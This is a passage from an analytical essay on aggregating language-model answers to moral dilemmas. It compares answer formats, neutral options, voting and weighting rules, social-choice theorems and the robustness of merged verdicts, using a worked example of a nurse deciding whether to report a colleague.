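$$\frac{V_{\text{form}}}{F}+\frac{V_{\text{repeat}}}{F\,R}$$

where $V_{\text{form}}$ is the variance between forms and $V_{\text{repeat}}$ is the variance between repeats of one form. Huang ran each form four or five times, and the 10 percent appears to describe the noise left after averaging those repeats. A single call would then be noisier, with $V_{\text{repeat}}$ at about 0.5 when $V_{\text{form}}$ is 0.9. With 24 calls, repeating one form 24 times leaves a variance of 0.92. Six forms run four times each leave 0.17, and 24 forms run once each leave 0.06.

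The second term depends only on the total number of calls, so spreading them over more forms never makes the estimate noisier, even when chance is the larger source of variation, as it often is with yes-or-no answers. Spreading the calls would still be better in the original table of four nurse forms, where chance within forms accounts for about 85 percent of the variance of a single answer.

### Why format matters most near a tie

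With a rating-based stance for each dilemma, Huang could ask where the yes-or-no format does the most damage. The proposed model gives two probabilities of endorsing a course, one when a pull favors it and one when the pull opposes it:

$$p_{\pm}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta\pm m)/s}}$$

The number $m$ is the strength of the pull, in the same units as the stance. The number $s$ describes how gradually the model moves from one verdict to the other as its stance changes. Suppose the nurse's case has $\theta=0.1$, $m=0.3$ and $s=0.2$. The probability of "report" is then 0.88 in one form and 0.27 in the other. If $\theta$ were 0.9, the two probabilities would be above 0.99 and 0.95, and the same pull would be hard to detect.

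The formula also supports averaging opposite forms, because the average of $p_+$ and $p_-$ is above one half exactly when $\theta$ is positive. This assumes that the pull is equally strong in both directions.

A model can therefore have a small average bias either because it resists bias or because few dilemmas were close for it. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning showed almost no word pull even though 17 of the 18 dilemmas were near a tie for it, which is fairly good evidence of resistance. Gemini 3 Flash also had small pulls on average, but only three dilemmas were near a tie for it, so its biases had little chance to show.

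Huang tested the formula on ten new dilemmas with Claude Haiku 4.5. The formula predicted an average word pull of −0.44 (observed: −0.49) and, for position, −0.37 (observed: −0.32). But its predictions for individual dilemmas were weak, and for position the average from the old dilemmas would have predicted better than the formula.

### Letting the model use its own words

In another part of the experiment, models stated what they would do in their own words, and a second model classified each reply as choosing one course, the other, or "no clear commitment". Classifiers from two companies both found a commitment in 97.5 percent of 23,035 replies, and they always agreed on which course those replies chose. They disagreed only about whether a reply committed to either course, and Huang's own reading of 120 difficult cases found the same weakness.

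The high rate of commitment is partly due to the instructions. One of the prompts began "You must decide" and asked for "the single course of action you would take". This kind of free-text prompt removes the labels but still pressures the model to choose. A chatbot free to discuss the nurse's problem would probably commit less often.

Free text, ratings and balanced binary answers largely agreed. For each configuration, Huang compared the stances from free text with those from ratings across the dilemmas, and the median correlation was 0.87. The correlation between free text and balanced binary answers was also 0.87. The formats can thus produce much the same ordering of dilemmas, even in models whose single yes-or-no answers are nearly useless.

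Agreement between formats also helps identify real differences between models. On one dilemma, drawn from events in Rwanda, Gemini 3 Flash had a stance of +0.99, while most other models had strongly negative stances. Its free-text answers supported the same course of action as its ratings, so a misread scale is unlikely to explain the difference.

A correlation of 0.87 doesn't guarantee the same verdict on every case. Two formats can rank the dilemmas in the same order but place the point of indifference differently, so the nurse's case could fall just above it in one format and just below it in the other. The three formats also use the same story text, so any bias from how the story is told could affect all of them.

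### Forced choices between lives

Many people would refuse to make certain comparisons. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models which of two outcomes they preferred and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders, usually ten times in each order, and fitted a utility to every outcome, a number that is higher for outcomes the model tends to choose.

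To compare lives, they varied the number $N$ of people from each country $X$ and fitted a curve:

$$U_X(N)=a_X\ln N+b_X$$

Mazeika and colleagues then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, about ten lives in the United States had the same utility as one in Japan. They describe such results as deeply ingrained biases, and note that asking the model about them directly may produce a denial.

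The ratio of ten depends on how much the model responds to the number of lives, so it need not reflect an intense preference. If the slope $a$ is the same for both countries, ten American lives equal one Japanese life when the two values of $b$ differ by $a\ln 10$, or about $2.3a$. A model that hardly distinguishes one death from ten has a small $a$, so even a slight preference between countries produces a large ratio.

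Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the forced choice was responsible. They gave GPT-4o every pairing of the same 11 countries, in both directions, with two rating scales. The four-point scale required a preference, and the model again favored some countries over others. The five-point scale added "No preference" in the middle, which GPT-4o chose for every pair, so every country scored 0.50.

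Adding one option thus removed the whole ranking. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell averaged ratings rather than calculating exchange rates, so the studies did not measure quite the same thing. But their own two scales differed only in the middle option, so comparing them isolates the effect of that option. Testing more wordings would not have revealed the problem. Mazeika and colleagues had already tried different languages, labels and phrasings and found that the preferences stayed much the same, but they kept the forced choice in those checks.

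### Indifference or non-disclosure

One explanation is that GPT-4o has no real preference between the countries, and the forced format turns weak associations into a ranking. Mazeika and colleagues found evidence that forced answers can hide indifference. When offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o always chose "A", whichever option had that label. With $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and with $1,000 it chose the car in both. Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always A" as expressing indifference, and averaging over both orders correctly turns it into an even split. But the ranking of countries remained after this averaging, so always choosing "A" cannot explain it.

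The other explanation is that the neutral option lets the model avoid revealing a preference. Companies train chatbots to treat people equally, and "No preference" is the obviously acceptable answer to a question about whose life is worth more. A preference could still affect decisions in which the model has to choose and nationality is not the obvious subject. We can't tell from the neutral answers alone which explanation is right, because we would expect those answers under either one.

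Offering neutral options can change how closely a model's abstract values match its choices in particular cases. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and then choose actions in 3,000 dilemmas where those values conflicted. When the models had to pick a side in both parts, the value rankings from the two parts often matched poorly. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the abstract comparisons also allowed "Equal Preference" and "Depends" and the researchers discarded those replies.

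The preferences that models stated even when they could have stayed neutral were the better predictor of their choices. If the neutral replies had mostly hidden real preferences, discarding them should have made the match between stated preferences and choices worse. The result therefore supports reading neutral replies about ordinary values as indifference. It is weaker evidence for questions comparing lives in different countries, where a model has more reason to avoid an unequal answer.

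Neutral options have a drawback too. In the abstract comparisons, models gave neutral replies between 48 and 100 percent of the time. When Mahajan and colleagues also allowed neutral replies in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because so few definite choices remained. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) dropped its "Balanced" option because every model in a pilot chose it over a selfish or a generous option every time.

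No standard correction converts forced answers into unforced ones. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, cites one study in which models' survey answers looked close to random after the researchers adjusted for order and labels. It cites another in which cultural patterns became stronger when the models no longer had to choose from a fixed list.

The right format may depend on what the question is for. A forced choice suits a model that will have to allocate a scarce resource, while a neutral option better suits a chatbot that may decline to rank people. In the nurse's case, "neutral" could mean that the two options are equally good, that the answer depends on the hospital's rules, or that the nurse should talk to the colleague first.

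## Rules for turning many answers into one

After choosing the wordings, option orders and answer format, a researcher still has to choose a rule for combining the answers, and reasonable rules can produce opposite verdicts from the same answers.

Suppose a model answers the nurse question in three wordings, and the probability of "report" is 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10. The mean is 0.40, so averaging gives "do not report". Taking the majority verdict within each wording and then the majority across wordings gives "report", by two to one.

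The mean suits a company that wants to forecast its chatbot's advice, if users choose the three wordings equally often. The two-stage vote ignores how lopsided the answers to each wording are. It gives the same verdict as the median, 0.55, so one extreme wording can't outweigh the other two. A researcher might prefer the vote if the third wording could contain an unnoticed loaded phrase.

The two-stage vote is less repeatable here because two wordings are close to a tie. With 25 chains per wording, each of these two produces a majority for "report" 69 percent of the time, so the final verdict is "report" only 48 percent of the time. The mean of the same 75 chains gives "do not report" about 97 percent of the time. The two-stage vote would need about 380 chains per wording to return "report" 95 percent of the time.

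*When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) also uses two-stage voting, but within a single prompt. It divides 128 chains into 16 groups of eight, and each group's majority answer becomes one vote. These groups differ only by chance, so with two options and many chains, grouping would not change the winner. But grouping by wording can reverse the verdict no matter how many chains there are, because answers can differ systematically between wordings.

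### What May's theorem justifies

Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out. The rule must work for every possible combination of votes. It must treat voters alike, so that two voters could exchange votes without changing the result. It must treat the options alike, so that reversing every vote reverses the result. If voters switch to an option, the result must never move away from that option, and a tie must break in its favor.

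These conditions suit chains from one prompt, because the chains differ only by chance and there is no reason to give any of them extra weight. But the theorem doesn't determine what counts as a voter. Majority rule gives "report" if the voters are the three wordings, but almost certainly gives "do not report" if they are 1,000 chains from each wording. Both votes meet all four conditions. The theorem also doesn't imply that the winning verdict is right, which would take something like the jury theorem and its premise about competence.

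There can also be good reasons to reject a condition. The nurse can still report next week but can't take a report back, so a cautious hospital might choose "report" only if at least two thirds of the chains give that answer, and "do not report" otherwise. That rule treats the options unequally, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes may be justifiable when there is a presumption in favor of one option, as with the presumption of innocence in a jury trial.

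### Abstention and confidence

Another rule requires two thirds of the votes for either verdict and abstains otherwise. It violates May's last condition, because one extra vote may not break a tie. Unanimity is the strictest version. The table shows the chance that each rule returns "report" from 25 chains.

| Share of chains ending in "report" | Majority | Two thirds | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
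| 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.27 | under 0.01 |
| 0.80 | over 0.99 | 0.95 | under 0.01 |
| 0.98 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | 0.60 |

When the share is 0.60, the two-thirds rule abstains 72 percent of the time, and the nurse learns from this that the model's answers were split. Under the unanimity rule, adding chains makes a verdict less likely. When the share is 0.98, 25 chains all end in "report" 60 percent of the time, but 101 chains do so only 13 percent of the time.

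Requiring more agreement does not always make decisions more reliable. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested this on 150 competition mathematics questions. They started from a majority vote over 16 answers, collected eight more answers by another method, and replaced the majority answer only if enough of the eight agreed on a different one. When the eight came from a more accurate model, raising the requirement from five matching answers to eight cut corrected errors from 9.04 to 0.52 per 100 cases. The share of replacements that corrected an error was 84 percent when seven had to agree and 54 percent when all eight had to, though the unanimous replacements involved only five questions.

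Confidence weighting counts every chain but gives some more weight than others. Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, describe a version in which the model estimates how likely each of its own answers is to be true. If $\tilde c_i$ is the rescaled confidence in chain $i$, the result is

$$\hat a=\arg\max_a\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[a_i=a]\,\tilde c_i$$

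On questions with known answers, this version matched the accuracy of a plain vote with over 40 percent fewer samples on average.

The researcher must also decide how much weight to give confidence. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) raises each candidate's confidence score to a power $\alpha$. Suppose two candidates are "report" with confidence 0.6 each, and one is "do not report" with confidence 0.9. With an $\alpha$ of 1, "report" wins by 1.2 to 0.9. With an $\alpha$ of 2, "do not report" wins by 0.81 to 0.72, and the verdict changes at an $\alpha$ of about 1.7. The geometry study tunes $\alpha$ on a separate set of problems with known answers, but there is no such set for the nurse's dilemma.

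Marina and colleagues' method has the same limitation. They train a small program to rank candidate answers by features such as how common an answer is and how similar the chains of reasoning behind it are. On one set of factual questions, the program did better with 18 samples than a plain vote did with 99. It learned from examples labeled with the right answer, so someone would have to supply those labels for moral questions.

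### Three options

Majority rule is no longer enough to choose a verdict when the nurse has a third option, such as speaking to the colleague first. Suppose 100 chains each rank the three options.

| Chains | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | report | speak first | say nothing |
| 33 | speak first | say nothing | report |
| 33 | say nothing | speak first | report |

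Plurality rule picks the option with the most first choices, which is "report" with 34. The Borda count gives three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third. "Speak first" wins with 233 points, ahead of "say nothing" with 199, and "report" comes last with 168. "Speak first" also beats each of the others in a direct vote, 66 to 34 against "report" and 67 to 33 against "say nothing".

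A self-consistency vote is a plurality vote, because it records only the final verdict from each reasoning chain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, plurality may be reasonable when voters state only their first choices, and it then satisfies generalized versions of May's conditions. But a researcher can easily ask a model to rank all the options, so the rankings are missing because of how the researcher set up the question.

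Plurality also lets whoever writes the list of options change the winner. If the researcher removes "say nothing", the 33 chains that favored it go to "speak first", which then beats "report" by 66 to 34. Under the Borda count, the ranking of two options can also change depending on where voters place a third. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, any rule that always produces a coherent ranking from any set of individual rankings and respects unanimous preferences must either have this kind of dependence or give one voter complete control.

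Voting directly on each pair of options avoids the dependence but may produce no ranking. Suppose a third of the chains rank "report" above "speak first" above "say nothing", a third rank "speak first" above "say nothing" above "report", and a third rank "say nothing" above "report" above "speak first". Then "report" beats "speak first", "speak first" beats "say nothing", and "say nothing" beats "report", each with two thirds of the vote. Every option loses to another, even though each chain's ranking is coherent.

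### Whether models' moral choices form a ranking

One model's choices between pairs of options can also form a cycle. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two short situations was morally worse. Each situation violated one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority or sanctity. The researchers tested all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in both presentation orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. They read the probability of each answer from the first token, so the models did no reasoning beforehand.

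In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking matched the model's more likely answer on every pair. Only eight sets had a ranking whose answer the model chose with a probability of at least 0.9 on every pair, and six of those came from GPT-5.2. Wasson and colleagues also tested whether a model might be switching between several coherent rankings from choice to choice, but only 13 sets were compatible with that.

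The first figure is better than it may look, because if coin flips had decided the 21 pairs, only about 0.24 percent of sets would have fitted a single ranking. But in the other 24 sets, a large enough vote on each pair would have produced a cycle.

Reversing the order of the two situations changed the ranking, or the violations of it, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok rated violations of physical care worst of the seven in one order and second least bad in the other.

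When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a coherent ranking, with physical care first and loyalty last. These rankings matched none of the rankings from the separate sets, and the researchers call them an "aggregation artifact".

Averaging answers across presentation orders can hide incoherence. Suppose that in one order a model always rates A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, and that it reverses every answer in the other order. Its choices form a cycle in both orders, but every pair averages to 0.5. A mixture of consistent rankings, each balanced equally by its reverse, would give the same averages.

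Some of the structure that appears after averaging may be real, since averaging over the two orders can expose a stable stance. Averaging over levels of severity is harder to defend, because it combines situations that might deserve different rankings. Wasson and colleagues did both at once, so their averages don't separate the two effects. The situations also differed in severity within each level. At all six levels, people had rated violations of physical care as more severe than violations of loyalty, which may explain why the models' averaged rankings agreed about the top and the bottom.

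### Voting on verdicts or on reasons

Each chain contains reasons as well as a verdict, and a vote on the reasons can contradict a vote on the verdicts. Suppose the nurse should report only if the false timesheet caused harm and no gentler remedy exists. Three chains accept this rule but disagree about the facts.

| | Harm was done | No gentler remedy exists | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain 1 | yes | yes | report |
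| Chain 2 | yes | no | do not report |
| Chain 3 | no | yes | do not report |
| Majority | yes | yes | do not report |

A majority vote on the verdicts gives "do not report". Majority votes on the reasons give "harm was done" and "no gentler remedy exists", which together imply "report". Each chain of reasoning is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions for reporting and rejects the conclusion. List and Pettit (2002) call this the discursive dilemma in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts where several judges decide a case together.

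When a conclusion requires three conditions, everyone can reject it even though a majority accepts each condition. List and Pettit describe three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. Each employee rejects a different one of the three necessary conditions and accepts the other two, so each condition passes by two votes to one, but all three employees vote against the device.

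The conflict can arise in an ordinary set of chains. If each chain independently accepts each of the nurse's two conditions with probability 0.6, each condition has 60 percent support, but only 36 percent of chains accept both and end in "report". In a large sample, the two methods disagree whenever that probability is between 0.5 and about 0.71.

Self-consistency discards the reasons, so its users are choosing to vote on verdicts, perhaps without realizing it. This is a mistake if both conditions hold and each chain has an independent 0.6 probability of being right about each. A large vote on the reasons would get both conditions right and imply "report", but only 36 percent of chains would reach that verdict. However, the chains' reliability on moral reasons is no easier to check than their reliability on verdicts. Chains may also use different rules. One that appeals to loyalty and never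 mentions remedies casts no vote on the second condition.

List and Pettit prove that other methods besides majority voting have this problem. They consider rules that accept any combination of consistent judgments, treat all voters alike, and decide every proposition in the same way from the votes on it. When the propositions are connected, as the nurse's are, no such rule always produces a set of judgments that is complete and consistent and includes everything it implies, so any method must relax at least one of these requirements.

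- The voters' judgments may be similar enough to avoid the conflict. If the chains can be lined up so that those accepting any given proposition all stand on one side of those rejecting it, majority voting is consistent. Nothing guarantees that sampled chains will line up this way.
- One voter may decide everything. Returning a single chain with its reasons does this, and so gives coherent advice that ignores all the other chains.
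- Some propositions may take priority, as when a vote on the reasons determines the verdict. People can disagree about which propositions come first. A chain that is sure reporting would be wrong might infer that a gentler remedy must exist.
- The rule may leave some propositions undecided. With three propositions, requiring more than two thirds support for each prevents contradictions, because any three majorities of that size have at least one chain in common, and that chain is consistent. In the nurse example, no proposition has more than two thirds support, so this rule decides nothing.

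Another approach is to choose the consistent set of judgments with the smallest total difference from the chains' judgments. In the nurse's case, the positions of all three chains tie.

Keeping the reasons doesn't necessarily change the verdict. Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Consensus*, sample chains from several models, merge steps that mean the same thing, and weight each step by how many chains state it. For a step $c$ that follows from earlier steps, the weight is

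$$W(c)=\alpha(c)\,\max_{h}\phi(h)$$

where $\alpha(c)$ is the share of chains that state the step, and $\phi(h)$ is the average weight of one set of premises behind it. If the nurse's reasons lead straight to the answer, "report" gets 1/3 × 2/3, or about 0.22. "Do not report" gets 2/3 × 1/2, or about 0.33, because more chains reach it, even though the reasons behind it have less support. The result matches the vote on verdicts, but a reader can see from the merged steps that both conditions for reporting had a majority.

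The method was tested on law, science, medicine, narrative reasoning and logic, but not on moral judgment. Across seven tests, it was right 69.4 percent of the time, compared with 69.0 percent for a plain vote, and used about four times as many tokens. It helped more when the top answers were tied, where it was right 8.6 percentage points more often than a random choice among them.

### Slight duties and grave wrongs

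A vote also ignores how high the stakes are in each chain's verdict. Suppose 60 of 100 chains end with a slight duty to report, because honest records matter a little in this case. The other 40 end with the verdict that reporting would be a grave wrong, because the colleague would lose the job that supports a sick child. The vote gives "report" by 60 to 40. If a grave wrong counts ten times as much as a slight duty, "do not report" wins by 400 to 60, and it would win at any ratio above 1.5.

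The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related result by Brighouse and Fleurbaey that weighting each vote by the voter's stake gives the greatest total benefit when voters have different amounts to gain or lose. The result doesn't transfer directly because a chain has nothing to gain or lose. A chain's rating only estimates how much the choice matters to other people, and 40 chains may all repeat the same exaggeration.

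Weighting by strength also requires a common scale, on which a difference of one unit means the same in every chain. One model answering the same prompt might use its scale more uniformly than 100 people would. But a chain about broken duties and a chain about lost income may have no shared unit. Huang also found that ratings depend partly on how the researcher words the scale.

If weights have no upper limit, a few extreme chains could determine the verdict. For example, if 99 chains give "report" a weight of 1 and one chain gives "do not report" a weight of 1,000, the verdict is "do not report". A scale from 0 to 10 prevents this, but the researcher's choice of maximum then determines how far a grave wrong can outweigh slight duties.

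Weighting answers by confidence doesn't solve the problem, because confidence is different from strength. A chain can express certainty that a duty is slight, or uncertainty about whether an act would be a grave wrong.

### Models that read every chain

The rules so far work on votes or scores, which free-text advice doesn't come with. In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) put all the sampled responses into a single prompt and asked the model to select the most consistent one. On the GSM8K word problems, with eight responses per question, Google's PaLM 2-L was right 90.2 percent of the time with this method and 90.4 percent with an ordinary vote. Shuffling the responses in the prompt made little difference to accuracy.

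With 16 responses, the model's selection matched the vote less often and accuracy on the word problems fell. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model struggled with the longer prompt and sometimes miscounted. They also found that asking for the "most detailed" response instead of the most consistent one improved summaries of long documents, so the instruction is part of the combination rule. For the nurse, asking for the most consistent reply would favor typical advice, while asking for the most detailed might favor whichever reply listed the most complications.

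Oh and Lee (2025), in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, compare learned numerical summaries of the responses and choose the most consistent response, so no model has to read them all. *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026) found that, on a yes-or-no test, voting did about as well as having a model read all the answers, but it did worse on a mathematics competition and a multiple-choice exam. On this evidence, having a model read all the answers may add little when the nurse has only two options.

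*BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026) describes a system for biomedical questions in which the reader can also write a new answer that combines parts of several candidates. Such a reader might advise the nurse to speak to the colleague first, even if every chain had ended in "report" or "do not report". This may be better advice than either verdict, but it would not show which verdict the model gives most often. The reader's output is also one more sample from a model, so a second reading of the same chains could produce a different answer.

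When a language model reads several answers and chooses one, it can be hard to tell how it made the choice. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) gives two examples in which a model had to find the most consistent response. It checked the responses step by step on a mathematics problem but went straight to a conclusion on a programming task. The paper suggests that the mathematics problem was easier to check because it had a definite answer. If so, a model might also skip the checking on a moral dilemma.

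Merging answers through text can also lose facts. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) took clear-cut cases from Scruples, a collection of everyday moral anecdotes, and kept those that a single model judged correctly. After several models discussed these cases, the final judgment was wrong in 19.2 percent of them, which the researchers attribute to relevant facts dropping out of the discussion. Some of these errors might have appeared without discussion, because a model that judged a case correctly once could get it wrong by chance on a second attempt. A single reader that sees every chain in full should also lose fewer facts than a group that passes messages back and forth.

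### Weighting models by reliability

In *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combine scores from several models and give more influence to the models they estimate to be more reliable. They used 42,501 dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole?", which GPT-4o mini had summarized in neutral language. Each model rated how acceptable the conduct was, from 0 to 1, under five headings: justice, virtue, deontology, utilitarianism and commonsense morality.

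The method assumes that each case has a hidden label, acceptable or unacceptable, and that a model's scores cluster around one average for acceptable cases and another for unacceptable ones. It estimates the labels from the scores, uses them to re-estimate each model's averages and spread, and repeats until the numbers settle. If $a_m$ is model $m$'s score and $f_m(a_m\mid\phi)$ is how likely that score is under label $\phi$, the collective probability that the conduct is acceptable is

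$$\gamma=\frac{P(\phi=1)\prod_m f_m(a_m\mid 1)}{\sum_{\phi\in\{0,1\}}P(\phi)\prod_m f_m(a_m\mid\phi)}$$

A model has more influence when its two clusters are tight and far apart. GPT-4o mini's averages were 0.66 and 0.42, while those of Llama 2 13B, an older open model, were 0.53 and 0.40.

Multiplying the terms treats each model as independent evidence. Kohli found that nine judges were worth about two independent votes, which suggests that multiplying would make the collective probability too confident.

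Yuan and colleagues tested the method by adding a fake model that assigned 0 or 1 at random. With plain averaging, the fake model agreed with the collective verdict more than any real model did, because its extreme scores outweighed the moderate scores of the others. With reliability weighting, the fake model had little effect. This is good evidence that the weighting protects against noise, but if most of the models shared a bias, the method would rate them as reliable and reduce the influence of a lone model that avoided the bias.

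Yuan and colleagues say they aim for "coherence over correctness", since social dilemmas rarely have objectively correct answers. "Reliability" is therefore a misleading name for their measure of how well a model's scores separate the cases that the group as a whole labels acceptable from those it labels unacceptable. They also adjusted how Llama 2 13B represents the words for two moral theories, to bring its judgments closer to the consensus. Its score for deontology rose from 37.7 to 59.0 on a 100-point measure of agreement. They take such gains as a sign that the consensus contains coherent moral knowledge, but a model could also learn to match a consensus that is consistently wrong.

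Yuan and colleagues combined four versions of Llama that agreed only weakly with one another. The same adjustment made the weakest version agree slightly less with the consensus, and they argue from this that their method does not invent a consensus where there is none. But the formula still produces a number for every case, so someone has to check how well the models agree. They acknowledge that, without a ground truth, what makes one moral consensus better than another remains an open question.

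A researcher could apply the same method to one model by treating each wording of a question as a separate judge. The third wording of the nurse question had a probability of 0.10. If its style disagreed with the other two on many cases, the method would probably give that style less weight. The verdict would then move towards "report", even if the third wording described the case most fairly.

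## Is the aggregate a well-defined answer?

Several of the choices described so far can reverse the nurse's verdict without any change in the model. Whether the model still has a definite answer depends on what "well defined" means. The phrase has at least four meanings, and a merged verdict can satisfy some but not others.

### Four meanings of "well defined"

A specification is the full list of choices that fixes an aggregate. Let $V(s)$ be the verdict that specification $s$ produces.

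- Existence: $V(s)$ has a value.
- Uniqueness: it has only one value.
- Invariance: the value stays the same when someone changes an irrelevant feature of the question, such as which option comes first.
- Robustness: $V(s)=V(s')$ for any two reasonable specifications $s$ and $s'$.

Once the model, settings and prompts are fixed, each verdict has a definite probability under each question form. The weighted average of those probabilities is therefore a definite number too, even if nobody has calculated it, and sampling only estimates it. "What the model thinks about the nurse" does not specify such a number, because it leaves the wording, the format and everything else open.

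Uniqueness also requires a rule for ties, such as "a tie counts as 'do not report'". Tossing a coin is not enough, because it fixes only the probability of each verdict, so two people who follow the same specification can get different verdicts.

Order averaging secures part of invariance, because equal weight on every order removes any dependence on the starting order. Wording has no such guarantee.

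Nothing in the procedure secures robustness. More chains give a better estimate of $V(s)$ and no information about $V(s')$.

### What a specification has to fix

The table gives one complete specification for the nurse question.

| Item | One way to fix it |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact identifier, and the dates of the calls |
| Settings | Temperature 0.7, a limit of 2,000 tokens of reasoning, no system prompt |
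| Question forms | Three wordings, each with both option orders; "A" always labels the option listed first |
| Form weights | One third for each wording, split equally between the two orders |
| Answer format | A choice between two labels after reasoning; the last label in the reply counts, and replies without a label are dropped |
| Combination rule | Average the shares of "report"; above one half means "report", and a tie means "do not report" |

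The number of chains affects only the precision of an average or a majority vote. It can change the result under a unanimity rule, so the specification should include it.

Some items are easy to miss. Huang found that a command-line program for using Claude added, by default, a 17,766-character prompt about software engineering and descriptions of 30 tools to every question. A researcher who sent the nurse question through that program would have controlled only a small part of what the model read. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), which ranked eight model variants by how repeatable their outputs were, lists several undocumented choices that could change the main result even if the outputs stayed the same. One was how long to wait before classifying a slow model as unavailable.

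### Sixteen specifications and two dilemmas

Suppose a researcher has three wordings of a question, and the third is the most sympathetic to the colleague. The researcher considers two temperatures, two answer formats, two sets of weights for the wordings and two combination rules all reasonable, which makes 16 specifications. One set of weights treats the wordings equally. The other gives them 20, 20 and 60 percent, based on how often users write each one. One combination rule is the mean, and the other is the two-stage vote described earlier, with the wordings weighted.

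The researcher applies all 16 to the timesheet case and to a case in which the colleague has been stealing patients' morphine and replacing it with water. The numbers are invented, and the averages are in brackets.

| Case | Temperature and format | *p* in the three wordings | Equal weights, average | Equal weights, vote | Usage weights, average | Usage weights, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
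| Morphine | 0.3, labels | 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 | report (0.97) | report | report (0.96) | report |
| Morphine | 0.7, labels | 0.97, 0.95, 0.90 | report (0.94) | report | report (0.92) | report |
| Morphine | 0.3, yes or no | 0.98, 0.96, 0.91 | report (0.95) | report | report (0.93) | report |
| Morphine | 0.7, yes or no | 0.94, 0.92, 0.86 | report (0.91) | report | report (0.89) | report |
| Timesheet | 0.3, labels | 0.80, 0.70, 0.30 | report (0.60) | report | do not (0.48) | do not |
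| Timesheet | 0.7, labels | 0.70, 0.60, 0.45 | report (0.58) | report | report (0.53) | do not |
| Timesheet | 0.3, yes or no | 0.70, 0.55, 0.10 | do not (0.45) | report | do not (0.31) | do not |
| Timesheet | 0.7, yes or no | 0.65, 0.55, 0.45 | report (0.55) | report | report (0.51) | do not |

All 16 specifications give "report" for the morphine. For the timesheet, nine give "report" and seven give "do not report". Each specification gives exactly one verdict, so the timesheet case lacks only robustness.

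### The argument from arbitrariness

The timesheet case illustrates an argument that merged verdicts are partly arbitrary. If reasonable specifications sometimes give different verdicts, and nothing in the model makes one specification the right one, then the verdict depends partly on which specification is chosen, and it is misleading to call it simply the model's view.

There is good evidence that specifications disagree. Besides the procedures described earlier, van Nuenen and Sachdeva tried giving the models no instructions. Only 35.7 percent of verdicts were the same in all three conditions, with the explanation first, with the instructions in the system prompt and with no instructions. Much of the disagreement arose because models without instructions gave free-form advice, often with no verdict. On unedited stories, the models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2 percent of cases when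 they had to give the verdict first and in 9.2 percent when they had no instructions.

Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, found similar instability outside ethics. GPT-4.1 judged which of two fixed answers was better on 500 mathematics and coding prompts, in 17 runs under eight defensible sets of instructions. The outcome stayed the same throughout for 26.4 percent of the prompts. Chance accounts for part of this instability, since repeating the default setup changed 21.2 percent of outcomes. But asking for a verdict without reasoning, which also removed some other instructions, changed more outcomes than repetition did, by 28.2 percentage points.

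The claim that the model selects no specification is harder to establish, because some items have plausible defaults. Temperature 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and a company's product comes with its own settings and system prompt. A default is harder to find for wordings, and Scherrer and colleagues leave their weights to the analyst. A language model also assigns a probability to the text of a question, and those probabilities could serve as the weights, but longer texts nearly always get lower probabilities, so the shortest wording would dominate. Correcting for length would be another choice for the analyst, and the weights would still mostly reflect which phrases are common in the training text, which seems a poor reason to give one wording more weight in the verdict about the nurse.

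The argument therefore succeeds for cases like the timesheet, but its conclusion is limited because the model still contributes to the verdict. In the morphine case, the model determines the verdict under every specification considered. Claims about many questions can also be more stable than single verdicts. Yorke's eight setups gave overall scores between 49.4 and 53.9 out of 100, even though nearly three quarters of the individual outcomes changed at least once. Similarly, the claim "this model usually favors reporting misconduct" might be robust even if the model's verdict on the timesheet is not.

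### Weights on specifications

Averaging over the specifications to resolve the nine-to-seven split also requires a choice of weights. Counting each specification once gives "report". But if the researcher adds a third set of form weights, 15, 25 and 60 percent, the eight new specifications give two verdicts for "report" and six against, and the total becomes 11 to 13. The result reverses even though the new weights nearly match the usage weights.

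Someone could average over different ways of weighting the specifications, but those would need weights as well, and so on without end. This is the regress. It matters only in some cases, because a weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest of the scores it combines:

$$\min_s x_s\;\le\;\sum_s w_s x_s\;\le\;\max_s x_s$$

Here $x_s$ is the score under specification $s$, and the weights $w_s$ are not negative and add up to 1. In the morphine case, the averages run from 0.89 to 0.97, so no weights at any level of the regress could produce "do not report". In the timesheet case, they run from 0.31 to 0.60, so the weights could produce either verdict.

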